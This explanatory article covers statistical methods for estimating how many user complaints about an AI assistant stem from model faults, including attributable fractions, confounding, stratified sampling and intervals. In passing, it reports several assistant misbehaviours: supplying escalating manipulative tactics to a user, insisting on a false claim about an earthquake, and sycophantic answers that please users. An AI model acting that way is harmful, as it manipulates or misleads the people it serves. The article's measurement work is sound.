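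Let a now stand for the share of complaints that contain a fault, not the chance of complaining as in the earlier formula. Let b stand for the share of comparison conversations that contain one. If complaints are rare and nothing else drives both faults and complaints, then

attributable share = (a − b) / (1 − b)

With a = 0.40 and b = 0.20, this gives 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

To see why, take 100 complaints. Sixty involve no fault, so something else must have prompted them. The comparison sample has one faulty conversation for every four without a fault. If those other causes are equally likely to affect both kinds of conversation, there should be another 15 complaints from users who met a fault but would have complained anyway. That leaves 25 of the 40 complaints involving a fault to attribute to the faults. Subtracting 20 from 40 would give too low an answer, because the 20% background rate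 applies only to the 75 complaints that would have come anyway.

The formula is a rearrangement of one that Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, take from the epidemiological literature:

attributable share = a × (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk, which is the probability of a complaint after a fault divided by the probability of a complaint without one. The developer can't calculate RR directly from the two samples, because it chose how many complaints and how many comparison conversations to review. It can calculate the *odds ratio*, which is (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.20 / 0.80), or about 2.67. Using that for RR gives 25% again.

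The odds ratio is close to the relative risk only when the outcome is rare. Dislikes are easily rare enough, at 1.6 per 1,000 sessions in the Yuanbao logs, but objections to coding agents may be too common. When Yang and colleagues drew a comparison sample of messages from other sessions, 17.90% expressed dissatisfaction. If 40% of conversations included a complaint, the same a and b would correspond to an attributable share of about 17%, not 25%. The formula works even when complaints are common if the developer draws the comparison sample from all conversations, including those with complaints.

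The developer can also work out how many complaints would remain if the model committed no faults. Benichou (2007) explains in *Biostatistics and epidemiology* that case-control data can give disease rates only when combined with population counts. The rate without the exposure is the overall rate multiplied by one minus the attributable share. With 1.6 dislikes per 1,000 sessions and an attributable share of 25%, the remaining rate would be 1.2 dislikes per 1,000.

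The comparison uses up labels and makes the result less precise. If reviewers divide 1,000 verdicts equally between the two samples, the 95% confidence interval around the 25% runs from about 19% to 31%. If they instead use all 1,000 on complaints, the interval for the faulty share is narrower, from 37% to 43%, but that share doesn't show whether the faults caused the complaints.

Privacy can also limit the comparison, because users who never sent feedback haven't offered their conversations for review. If the developer may read only the conversations of users who have opted in, it should include only complaints from opted-in users. Otherwise the two samples will differ in more than whether the user complained.

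### Why hard tasks break the formula

The formula also assumes that nothing else makes both faults and complaints more likely, but difficult tasks probably do. In the student pilot by Ojewale and colleagues, 32.0% of coding conversations failed, compared with 11.5% of those about planning and advice. Each group had only about 25 conversations, so the percentages are rough. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that satisfaction fell as coding conversations grew longer and bug fixing took up more of them. A user who has spent hours on a bug may dislike even a correct answer.

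In the following invented example, faults have no effect whatsoever on whether users complain.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 250,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with a model fault | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Complaints | 2,250 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Share of complaints with a model fault | 50% | 10% | 40% |

People complain nine times as often about hard tasks, whether or not the model makes a mistake. The combined figures, after rounding, are the same as before (a = 0.40 and b = 0.20), so the formula still gives 25%, although the true attributable share is zero.

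Comparing complaints with conversations about equally hard tasks solves the problem here. Among hard tasks, half the complaints and half the comparison conversations contain a fault, so the formula gives zero, as it does for easy tasks. In a real review, the developer would calculate the attributable share in each stratum, then average these shares, weighting each stratum by its share of all complaints. Benichou describes stratification and regression as the usual ways to adjust such estimates. Regression is useful when there are too many differences to give each combination its own stratum.

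Topic is an obvious feature to match the two samples on. Complaint severity can't be used, because the comparison conversations have no complaint to grade. Matching is safer on features that were settled before the model could make a mistake, such as the first request, the attached files and the available tools.

Conversation length is hard to control for. A long conversation gives the model more chances to err and the user more chances to object, so ignoring length would bias the comparison. But mistakes also make conversations longer. In Ojewale and colleagues' pilot, 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up message failed, compared with 12.0% of those without one. Matching on final length would compare complaints with other conversations that had gone wrong, which would hide part of the effect the developer wants to measure.

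One compromise is to review both the complaint conversation and a comparison conversation only up to the turn where the user complained. If a user complained after the fifth reply, reviewers judge the first five replies in that conversation and in a comparison conversation with at least five. This also leaves out faults that came after the complaint and so can't have caused it. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. The assistant described a different earthquake, and when the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. The second answer came after the user's first objection, so it can't explain that objection.

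Tasks within a stratum will still differ in difficulty, because a single topic such as coding can include both fixing a missing bracket and carrying out a month-long migration. The harder tasks may still lead to more faults and more complaints, so the adjusted estimate is probably still too high if difficulty is the main factor the adjustment leaves out.

### OpenAI's comparison of conversations that turned sour

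Sheahan's January 2026 study used internal OpenAI reasoning models as judges to review past ChatGPT conversations, limited to those from users whose settings allowed it. When a user's mood had worsened, the judges checked whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might have caused the change. They then grouped the problems they found into themes.

The rate of Model Spec violations was roughly twice as high in the soured conversations as in the comparison conversations. This is decent evidence that users' reactions help to find faults, which was the purpose of the study. But the attributable share can't be calculated from the ratio alone, and Sheahan doesn't publish the two rates behind it. If 1% of the comparison conversations and 2% of the soured ones contained a violation, the ratio would be two and the formula would give an attributable share of about 1%. Rates of 20% and 40% would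 have the same ratio, but the formula would give 25%.

The post doesn't describe the comparison group either, so we can't tell whether the two groups covered similar subjects. People discussing a break-up may become sadder as they talk, and their conversations may also give the model more opportunities to break a rule. One user repeatedly asked for help making a girl cry, and the assistant supplied increasingly manipulative tactics. The assistant clearly broke a rule, and the user, who had tied their sense of worth to getting a response from her, did become more anxious. The advice may have added to the anxiety, but the user might have been just as anxious without it.

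The use of AI judges adds another uncertainty. OpenAI tested them against labels from human experts, and the more capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But the test set deliberately contained more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does, so the judges could raise many more false alarms per real problem in production. The judges were also looking for something that might explain a bad mood. If they searched the soured conversations more thoroughly than the others, that alone could have produced part of the difference.

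### A share of complaints and a single complaint

Even a sound estimate of 25% doesn't mean the model had a 25% chance of causing a particular complaint. Greenland and Robins show why with an invented group of people exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the exposure. The six extra cases are 25% of the total.

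One possibility is that the radiation caused mutations in six people and had no effect on the rest. Another is that it made everyone's leukaemia arrive five years early. In that case, eighteen people would have fallen ill within the 20 years without it, but the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. Greenland and Robins call the share of extra cases the *excess fraction* and the share to which the exposure contributed the *etiologic fraction*. The excess fraction is 25% under both possibilities, but the etiologic fraction is 25% under the first and 100% under the second. Even with a larger study, researchers couldn't tell the two possibilities apart without strong assumptions about the biology.

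Something similar can happen with complaints. Suppose a user would have complained about the message limit at the end of a session, but gets a wrong answer on the third turn and complains about that instead. The fault caused this complaint, but without it the user would still have complained in that conversation. The formula for the attributable share estimates the excess, so it counts this conversation as one that would have had a complaint anyway.

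In the worked example, 40 of every 100 complaints contain a fault and 25 are in excess. If the formula's conditions hold, faults helped cause at least 25 of the 40 and perhaps all of them. So for a randomly chosen complaint that contains a fault, the chance that the fault helped cause it is at least 62.5%. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to confuse a fraction calculated from rates with the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness.

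The relevant figure depends on the decision. A developer estimating how many complaints a better model would prevent needs the excess. Someone deciding whether a particular user deserves a refund cares more about whether the fault contributed to that complaint, and should look at the case itself.

Some faults prevent complaints, which is a bigger complication for assistants than for radiation. A sycophantic answer may please a user who would have disliked an honest one, so such faults can be more common in the comparison sample than among the complaints. Combining them with factual errors can make the errors look less important than they are, and can even make the estimated attributable share negative. Calculating the share separately for each kind of fault would reveal this.

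The shares for different causes also needn't add up to 100%. Greenland and Robins give the example of lung cancers that develop only because a person both smoked and was exposed to asbestos. Preventing either exposure would have prevented the cancer, so it counts fully toward each cause's share. Likewise, a user might forgive a wrong answer or a slow server alone but complain about both together. So if model faults have an attributable share of 25%, product faults and everything else can still account for more than 75%.

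### Asking reviewers about the cause

Reviewers could also judge, for each faulty case, whether the user would have complained anyway. This needs no comparison sample, and the answer is fairly clear from some complaints. If a user complains only about the message limit, a wrong date in the assistant's history answer probably wasn't the reason.

Many complaints are much harder to judge, because the user gives no reason or leaves some reasons out. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) notes that users' evaluations depend on their preferences as well as on the quality of the answer. It found that what users wrote next only partly revealed whether they were dissatisfied. In Ojewale and colleagues' pilot, neither the transcript nor the students' own notes revealed a specific problem in 11 of the 45 failed conversations. One student found some brainstorming "really generic" but thought that was inevitable,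 given how little information the model had about them.

Agreement between reviewers may also be poor. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied moments when developers pushed back against coding agents. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of these episodes. They agreed on the cause in 65% of them, the lowest agreement on any of six questions, and on whether the problem had been resolved in 92%. The test for cause was strict, because an episode could have several causes and the two lists had to match exactly. But the researchers only had to explain why the agent had gone wrong. Reviewers of complaints may agree less often, because they also have to guess whether the user would have complained without the fault.

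Reviewers may also blame a complaint on whatever fault they have just found. Tang and colleagues saw a similar error in the language model that first extracted their episodes. It sometimes flagged an agent's behaviour as wrong when the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. A second check rejected 46% of the extracted episodes for this and other reasons.

Reviewers can probably record what the user said more easily than they can guess what the user would have done. Suppose that of the 40 faulty cases per 100 complaints, the user names the fault in 22, names only something else in 8 and gives no reason in 10. If the users' stated reasons are accurate, faults prompted between 22 and 32 of the complaints. The comparison sample's estimate of 25 falls inside that range. If it had been 5 or 38, the developer should suspect that the two samples differ in difficulty, or that users aren't naming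 what annoyed them. For a fault that engineers already know how to fix, a better test is to release the fix to a random half of users and count the complaints from each half.

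## Drawing the sample by topic and severity

The faulty share and the attributable share depend on which complaints the reviewers read. People decide which complaints are eligible, how to group them and how many to draw from each group. A computer then picks the complaints at random.

### What goes into the frame

A complaint missing from the sampling frame can't be in the sample, however many reviews the developer pays for. Weighting can't correct for this, because the weights apply only to complaints that could have been selected.

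The developer has to decide which signals count as complaints and what period to cover. Dislikes and filed reports are easy to list, but a program has to find objections made in the chat, and it will miss some. If the developer improves that program in April, the list of April complaints to sample from will probably include more mild objections, and the share of responses judged faulty could change for that reason alone. Recording whether each complaint came from the dislike button, a report or the chat lets the developer compare complaints from the same source across periods.

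If a user marks an answer as disliked and then files a report about it, the same complaint appears on the list twice and has twice the usual chance of selection. The developer should merge the two entries before drawing the sample. If it notices the duplicate only afterwards, it can halve the complaint's weight.

Outages are a bigger problem. Suppose an outage adds 25,000 complaints to the invented month, and only 2% of them concern a conversation with a model fault. If the faulty share among the other 100,000 is 39.8%, the share for the whole month falls to 32.2%, though the model hasn't changed. It's better to give the outage hours their own stratum and publish the faulty share with and without it. Deleting the outage complaints would be wrong, because those users did complain. Reviewers still need to read some of them, since the model still makes its ordinary mistakes during an outage.

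Some users don't let the developer read their conversations, so their complaints count toward the monthly total but can't be reviewed. If they make up a fifth of all complaints and the faulty share among the rest is 39.8%, the share among all complaints could be from 31.8% to 51.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for unchecked model outputs and distinguishes them from confidence intervals. Reading more complaints from users who did consent would narrow the confidence interval but leave this wider range almost unchanged.

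The developer can get a single figure by assuming that, within a stratum, users who refuse are like users who agree. If it knows the topic of the unreadable complaints, perhaps from a category the user picked, it can then weight each stratum up to its full size. The assumption may be wrong, because people with an illness or a lawsuit could be more likely both to refuse and to ask hard questions. The developer should at least publish the fraction of complaints it couldn't read.

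The weights in a complaint review should come from the complaints, not from the topic mix of all the assistant's traffic, and the result describes only complaints. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes the classical way of weighting feedback to represent all traffic. The analyst estimates quality within each topic from the users who gave feedback, then combines the topics according to their share of all interactions. This works only if, within a topic, whether users give feedback is unrelated to whether the answer was good. According to the paper, dissatisfied users are over-represented in feedback. In a frame made entirely of complaints, the condition has no chance of holding.

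### One complaint, one conversation or one user

The developer also has to decide what one entry in the frame stands for. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which studied OpenAIReview, a public web tool in which a language model comments on research papers that people upload. Users could like or dislike each comment. Over thirteen weeks, the tool showed 27,587 comments and received 690 votes, 283 of them dislikes. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by likely reason. The largest group, 109 of the 283 (38.5%), was false positives, in which the tool had flagged a problem that wasn't there.

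One uploaded paper drew 41 of those 283 dislikes because one user had voted heavily. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that paper, the share of false positives fell to 33.9%, which means that about 27 of the 41 dislikes had been in that group. The ranking of the reasons stayed the same, so the main finding holds, but one user had shifted the largest figure by nearly five points in a deployment that covered 1,100 papers.

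Counting users instead of complaints can change the result much more than that. Suppose 40 of 100 complaints come from one user, whose conversations all contain a fault, and the other 60 come from 60 different users, 15 of whom met a fault. Then 55% of complaints involve a fault, but only 26% of users met one. A developer needs the figure for users to know how many people met a fault, and the figure for complaints to know what its complaint queue consists of.

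The faulty share is a share of complaints, so it makes sense for the sampling frame to list complaints. Reviewers judge the whole conversation, though, so if two sampled complaints are about the same conversation, one reading is enough for both. The developer should also report how many users the complaints came from and recalculate the share without the users who complained most, as Nguyen and colleagues recalculated their results without one paper.

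Users who file many complaints don't invalidate the confidence interval as long as the computer draws individual complaints and the developer only wants the share for this month's frame. They matter if the computer draws users and the reviewers read everything each user sent, because the developer may learn little more from 40 complaints by one person than from four. They also matter if the developer wants to predict next month's share, because that person may be gone by then.

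Nguyen and colleagues measure how many deliberately inserted errors the review systems catch, using a method that suits both cases. They redraw the papers at random with replacement, keep all the errors in each paper together, and recalculate the result. They repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A complaint review can do the same with users in place of papers.

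### Assigning topic and severity

The developer has to assign every complaint in the frame a topic and a severity before drawing the sample, because it needs to know the size of each stratum to weight it. With 100,000 complaints, simple rules or a cheap language model should assign these labels, using the user's first request, the text of the complaint and the product involved.

Severity here means how bad the consequences would be if the complaint were justified. Complaints about a dose of medicine, a tax return or code that deletes data are severe, unlike a complaint about the tone of a birthday poem. Severity must not depend on whether the model was at fault. If reviewers could reclassify a complaint as severe after finding a fault, the severe strata would fill up with justified complaints, and nobody would know how many unread complaints belonged there.

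The classifier's labels will often be wrong. Suppose it files a complaint about a late tax return under ordinary advice and writing, where reviewers read one complaint in 133, but the reviewer sees that it belongs under health, money and law, where they read one in 16. The reviewer should record the right topic but leave the weight at 133, because the complaint was sampled at the one-in-133 rate. Cutting the weight to 16 would remove 117 complaints from the total and, if the reviewer had found a fault, lower the estimate.

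Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any division into strata, provided that each stratum supplies at least one randomly chosen item. If reviewers read n of the N complaints in a stratum, each complaint has an n/N chance of selection and a weight of N/n. These multiply to one, so every complaint counts once on average.

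Choi and colleagues relied on the same fact when they grouped a model's answers to test questions by the model's stated confidence. The models they tested were often badly overconfident, by as much as 59.6 percentage points on one benchmark. But when the researchers simulated checking only some of GPT-5.5's answers, their estimates of its accuracy were almost unbiased.

Bad labels reduce precision. Stratifying increases precision by grouping complaints with similar fault rates, so if a classifier sorted complaints at random, the stratified sample would be no more precise than an unstratified one.

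They also make it harder to report on the severe complaints as a group. The developer has to include every sampled complaint that reviewers consider severe, at its original weight, whichever stratum the classifier put it in. If 1% of the 40,000 complaints about ordinary advice really concern health, money or law, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Those three represent 400 complaints, compared with 2,000 in the severe stratum, so about a sixth of the result would depend on three verdicts. It is therefore better for the classifier to call too many complaints severe than too few, since a harmless complaint in a severe stratum has only a small weight.

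Adding more strata doesn't always help. In the tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the error fell as the number of strata increased from two to five, then rose slightly with eight. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided each of four task groups into ten strata and found that, with 100 labels available, 30 of the 40 strata received only two. Five strata per group gave a smaller error. Each stratum needs at least two reviews, because a single verdict gives no information about how much the verdicts in that stratum vary.

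### The estimate and its margin

Suppose the invented month has these four strata, with true faulty shares that the developer doesn't know.

| Stratum | Complaints | Share of the frame (W) | Faulty share (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary advice and writing | 40,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Severe coding | 8,000 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Severe health, money or law | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

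For each stratum h, let W_h be its share of the frame, n_h the number of complaints that reviewers read, and p_h the share of those in which they find a model fault. The estimate for the whole frame is

faulty share = Σ (W_h × p_h)

If the reviewers found exactly the true shares, this would be 0.250 + 0.080 + 0.056 + 0.012 = 0.398, or 39.8%. This figure replaces the 30% from the earlier, simpler version of the month.

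Without the weights, the estimate could be well off. Suppose reviewers read 250 complaints from each stratum, and each sample had the same share of faulty cases as its stratum. They would find 125 + 50 + 175 + 150 = 500 faulty cases out of 1,000, and the unweighted estimate of 50% would be ten percentage points too high. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) reports a real example from machine translations of Buddhist scriptures. The sample over-represented high-risk passages, and 6.9% of the sampled translations had a major error. After weighting, the estimate was 2.9%.

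The variance of the stratified estimate is about

Σ (W_h² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. Each stratum is a small survey of its own, with the familiar variance p(1 − p)/n. Multiplying its result by W_h multiplies that variance by W_h squared. For the smallest stratum, W_h squared is 0.0004, so even a very rough estimate there hardly affects the overall figure.

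The exact formula also multiplies each term by about 1 − n_h/N_h, where N_h is the number of complaints in the stratum, because complaints that reviewers have read add no sampling error. This factor makes little difference when reviewers read one complaint in a hundred. If they read 250 of the 2,000 severe complaints about health, money or law, it narrows that stratum's margin from 6.1 points to 5.7.

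### Dividing 1,000 reviews among the strata

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the frame. *Equal allocation* gives every stratum the same number. *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the overall variance as small as possible by setting

n_h = n × W_h × S_h / Σ (W_k × S_k), where S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the strata. S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts within a stratum. It is highest, at 0.5, when half the complaints contain a fault, and zero when all or none do. One review would then reveal the verdict for the whole stratum. Neyman's rule therefore assigns more reviews to strata with many complaints and hard-to-predict verdicts. In this form it assumes that every review costs the same.

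The table shows how each rule divides 1,000 reviews among the strata, which are in the same order as before. The last two rows are attempts at a compromise.

| Design | Reviews per stratum | Overall margin (points) | Margin in the smallest stratum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 500, 400, 80, 20 | 3.0 | About 21 |
| Proportional | 500, 400, 80, 20 | 2.8 | 21 |
| Neyman | 548, 351, 80, 21 | 2.8 | 21 |
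| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Square root of stratum size | 401, 359, 160, 80 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Fixed minimum for severe strata | 450, 300, 125, 125 | 3.0 | 9 |

Stratifying reduces the overall margin of error very little here. The variance of a simple random sample comes partly from differences between the strata and partly from differences within them, and proportional allocation removes only the first part. In this example that part is 12% of the total, so an estimate from 1,000 stratified reviews is about as precise as one from 1,140 unstratified reviews. To gain much more, the developer would need strata that nearly separate the faulty complaints from the rest, which topic and severity can't do.

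Neyman allocation adds almost no precision over proportional allocation here. The faulty share ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 across the four strata, but the standard deviation ranges only from 0.40 to 0.50, so the two methods give similar quotas.

The outage is a better case for Neyman's rule. If those 25,000 complaints were a fifth stratum, proportional allocation would assign them 200 of the 1,000 reviews, even though nearly all of them have the same cause. Neyman's rule would assign them 71 and reduce the overall margin from 2.6 points to 2.4.

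Equal allocation estimates the overall figure less accurately than not stratifying, because it puts half the reviews into a tenth of the complaints. Choi and colleagues found the same in simulations with 8,000 test questions, where GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge of the variances. By the usual formula, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Most of GPT-5.5's answers had high stated confidence, so equal allocation put many labels into a few small groups.

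Under proportional allocation, reviewers read only 20 severe complaints about health, money or law, and the interval for the share runs from roughly 39% to 81%. With 20 reviews in each of two months, the share would have to change by about 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a developer could double the number of faults in medical answers without noticing. Equal allocation reduces the margin of error to 6 points.

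So the main reason to stratify in this example is to learn about rare, serious complaints. A sensible approach is to decide first how precise the estimates for the severe strata need to be, then divide the remaining reviews among the ordinary strata. The last design in the table gives each severe stratum 125 reviews and divides the other 750 between the ordinary strata roughly by Neyman's rule. The margins in the two severe strata are about 8 and 9 points. The overall margin is 3.0 points, the same as for a simple random sample and less than 0.2 points wider than under proportional allocation.

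The square-root rule gets a similar result without a chosen minimum. It is a reasonable default for a developer with dozens of strata, though it doesn't account for which small strata are important.

Rare cases that a team finds by searching need to be kept separate from a proportional sample when estimating rates. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, tests among other things how systems handle messages that depend on something said much earlier. Its proportional sample contained only 40 such messages. A search through 11,581 other messages found 364 more that could be scored, but all of them were chosen because they depended on earlier messages, so they couldn't be used to estimate how common such messages are. The paper computes rates for the traffic only from the proportional sample and never combines the two sets to calculate a rate.

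The severe strata in a complaint review don't have this problem, because the computer draws from them at random and the developer knows every complaint's chance of selection. But complaints that engineers add because they look interesting, or because a search for faults turned them up, are like the 364 extra messages. Engineers can learn a lot from these complaints, but they can't be counted in the faulty share.

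### Pilots and proxies for unknown variances

Neyman's rule requires knowing the faulty share in each stratum, which the review is meant to measure. One solution is to use part of the budget for a pilot that estimates these shares. Choi and colleagues describe a five-step version.

1. Draw ten cases at random from each stratum and review them.
2. If x of the ten contain a fault, estimate the share as (x + ½) / 11. Without this adjustment, a pilot that found no faults would give a standard deviation of zero, and the rule would see no reason to review that stratum any further.
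3. Calculate the standard deviation from this adjusted share.
4. Divide the remaining reviews in proportion to that standard deviation times the number of unread cases in the stratum.
5. Estimate each stratum's total as the faults found in the pilot plus the second-stage share multiplied by the number of cases outside the pilot.

Choi and colleagues count correct answers instead of faults, but the arithmetic is the same. In the last step, each pilot case stands only for itself, and the second draw represents all the other cases in the stratum. Averaging all the verdicts in a stratum would be simpler, but the pilot's results affect how many more cases the stratum gets, and therefore how much the pilot's verdicts count in the average, which can bias it.

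The drawback is that the pilot verdicts then contribute almost nothing. In the invented month, the pilot would use 40 reviews and leave 960. Even if it led to perfect quotas, the overall margin would be about 2.89 points, slightly worse than the 2.84 from a proportional sample of 1,000 complaints. A pilot could not have helped much in Choi and colleagues' simulation either, because at 200 labels perfect quotas beat proportional ones by only 0.05 points.

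Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the idea on 19 question-answering systems, using people's judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They used a fifth of the labels for a pilot, then used its results to set quotas for the rest. With the same kind of unbiased estimate as in step 5, none of the 19 results was more accurate than with plain proportional sampling. A simple average of all the labels was more accurate for 14 systems, but the averages were biased by up to 1.83 points. The usual 95% intervals around those averages contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

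Quotas can also be based on a smaller model's answers, which require no human labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues had a small model answer every test question ten times, and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning. They assumed that the larger model's results would be harder to predict where the small model's answers varied more, so they assigned more labels there. They also added a constant to every stratum's estimated standard deviation, so that no stratum would get too few labels just because the small model's answers varied little.

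On four benchmarks, the method needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9%. On one benchmark, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

They also compared allocation rules on one benchmark, with the strata fixed. The percentages are averages over five budgets, and mean squared error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

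| Allocation | Mean squared error, relative to a simple random sample |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Guided by the small model | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true variances | 82.8% |

Differences of a few points in this table may well be noise. At one budget, the small model's quotas even seemed to beat the ideal ones. The test questions also had definite answers that a program could check, whereas complaints about bad advice often have no such answer.

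A proxy can also make estimates much less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues used automatic scores to set quotas for their 19 systems and compared the results with proportional allocation over the same strata. Mean squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores rated one group of answers as almost certain to have good evidence, so the group's quota fell from 25 labels to five, even though people had rejected 23% of those answers.

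Overconfidence of this kind seems to be the main danger. When Liu, Zou and colleagues made the scores more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests. When they made the scores less extreme, which mostly moved the quotas back toward proportional ones, the error fell in 20. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata and a plain weighted average of the human labels. The theoretical calculations in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) are compatible with this advice. They show that unequal sampling rates save the most when, among other things, the AI predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

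For a monthly complaint review, last month's verdicts are probably the best guide for setting quotas. They require no extra work, and because the developer sets the quotas before this month's draw, the simple weighted average remains unbiased even if the quotas turn out to be poor. An AI judge's guesses could help with a topic that has no history, as long as every stratum keeps a decent minimum sample.

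### Intervals for small strata

The margins so far use the normal approximation, which works well for 1,000 reviews and a share near 40%. It is unreliable when a stratum has few reviews or a share close to 0 or 1. If reviewers read 20 of a stratum's 2,000 complaints and find no faults, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the 1,980 unread complaints could still contain faults.

Two better intervals are in common use. The *Wilson interval* contains every share that would be reasonably compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate share would imply. For an observed share p from n reviews, with z = 1.96, it runs from

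(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square-root term. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. It contains the true share at least 95% of the time, and usually more often than that, so it tends to be wider.

| Faults found in 20 reviews | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
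|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 12 | 38.5% to 81.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% | 36.1% to 80.9% |
| 19 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval is a good default for the share in a single stratum, and Metzger uses it for translation errors. The Clopper–Pearson interval makes more sense where underestimating the share would be dangerous, such as when a developer wants to claim that the model is rarely at fault in complaints about medicines.

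Neither formula applies directly to the overall share, because the reviewed complaints have different weights. The normal approximation usually works for the overall share if the variance formula is adjusted. Without the adjustment, a stratum in which reviewers found no faults adds nothing to the estimated variance, as if the developer knew its share exactly. Using (x + ½) / (n + 1) for the share in the variance formula, as Choi and colleagues do in their pilot, avoids this.

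If the overall share is close to 0 or 1, the developer can get a reasonable approximate interval by putting the weighted share and the effective sample size into Wilson's formula. The effective sample size is the number of simple random reviews that would have given the same variance. In the invented month, 1,000 reviews under equal allocation have an effective sample size of only about 670.

Choi and colleagues also give a limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any shares in the strata. For 1,000 reviews allocated proportionally, it guarantees that the estimate will be within about 4.3 points of the true share at least 95% of the time. This margin is much wider than the 2.8 points given by the normal approximation, but the guarantee may be worth using when a regulator or a contract requires a stated level of certainty.

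A developer that publishes a separate interval for every stratum should expect some of them to miss the true share. With four independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses is about 19%, and with 20 it is about 64%. An alarming result in one small stratum is a good reason to read more complaints from it. If the computer shuffled each stratum at the start and reviewers have been working down the list, they can continue from where they stopped. The developer should report that it extended the sample because of the first result, since deciding whether to continue based on what reviewers find can bias the estimated share for that stratum.

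## When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can read the same sample and disagree about what share of it is faulty. Sampling more complaints won't fix this, because the reviewers would disagree about those too. The remedy depends on why they disagree.

### Four reasons for a split verdict

Sometimes one reviewer has made a mistake. Suppose a user complains that the assistant's holiday budget is wrong. The reply lists 14 costs in a table, and the total is €90 too low. One reviewer adds up the column and records a model fault. The other checks a couple of the prices and records no fault, but changes the verdict as soon as someone points out the wrong total.

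In other cases a reviewer lacks subject knowledge. For example, a user who takes lithium asks whether ibuprofen is fine for a sore back, and the assistant says it is. A pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels. A reviewer who doesn't know this sees a clear, polite answer and may not find the fault even after rereading it many times.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a language model described how engineers tested a microphone array before using it. A model developer criticised the answer for lacking detail and leaving out crucial information. An expert in the field also noticed that it had the order of the tests wrong.

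Careful, well-informed reviewers can disagree because they lack context. For example, a user may complain that the assistant ignored an attached contract. Without the log, which would show whether the upload worked, one reviewer may assume that it did and blame the model, while the other assumes that it failed and blames the software.

Finally, reviewers can disagree about what the assistant owed the user. For example, a user writes that they have barely eaten since a break-up and asks for help with a message to their ex. The assistant writes the message and adds a sentence suggesting that they talk to a friend or a doctor, and the user complains that it was cold. One reviewer thinks the assistant should have asked about the eating first. Another thinks it was right to give the help requested, because a user who feels interrogated may leave. The reviewers may be applying different standards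 of fault or interpreting the same standard differently.

### How much training can remove

Training does little to prevent slips, because people who know the rules still make mistakes when they are tired. A checklist or a second reader probably helps more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues made a list of 20 error patterns and watched ten scientists use it to judge a model's answers about papers they had written. The list appeared to help them notice errors they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Because the scientists knew their own papers, they probably did not miss these errors through ignorance of the subject. But the study was small and qualitative, and it does not report how often a checklist prevents slips.

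A day of training can't give an editor a pharmacist's knowledge, but it can teach the editor to leave questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist. The developer already knows each complaint's topic from the strata, so it can send complaints to the relevant specialists.

There is little evidence that such matching reduces disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI responses met written medical criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Working within their own specialty made no detectable difference to how often they disagreed. However, the analysis had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. It also can't show whether a physician does better than an editor, because all the reviewers were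 physicians.

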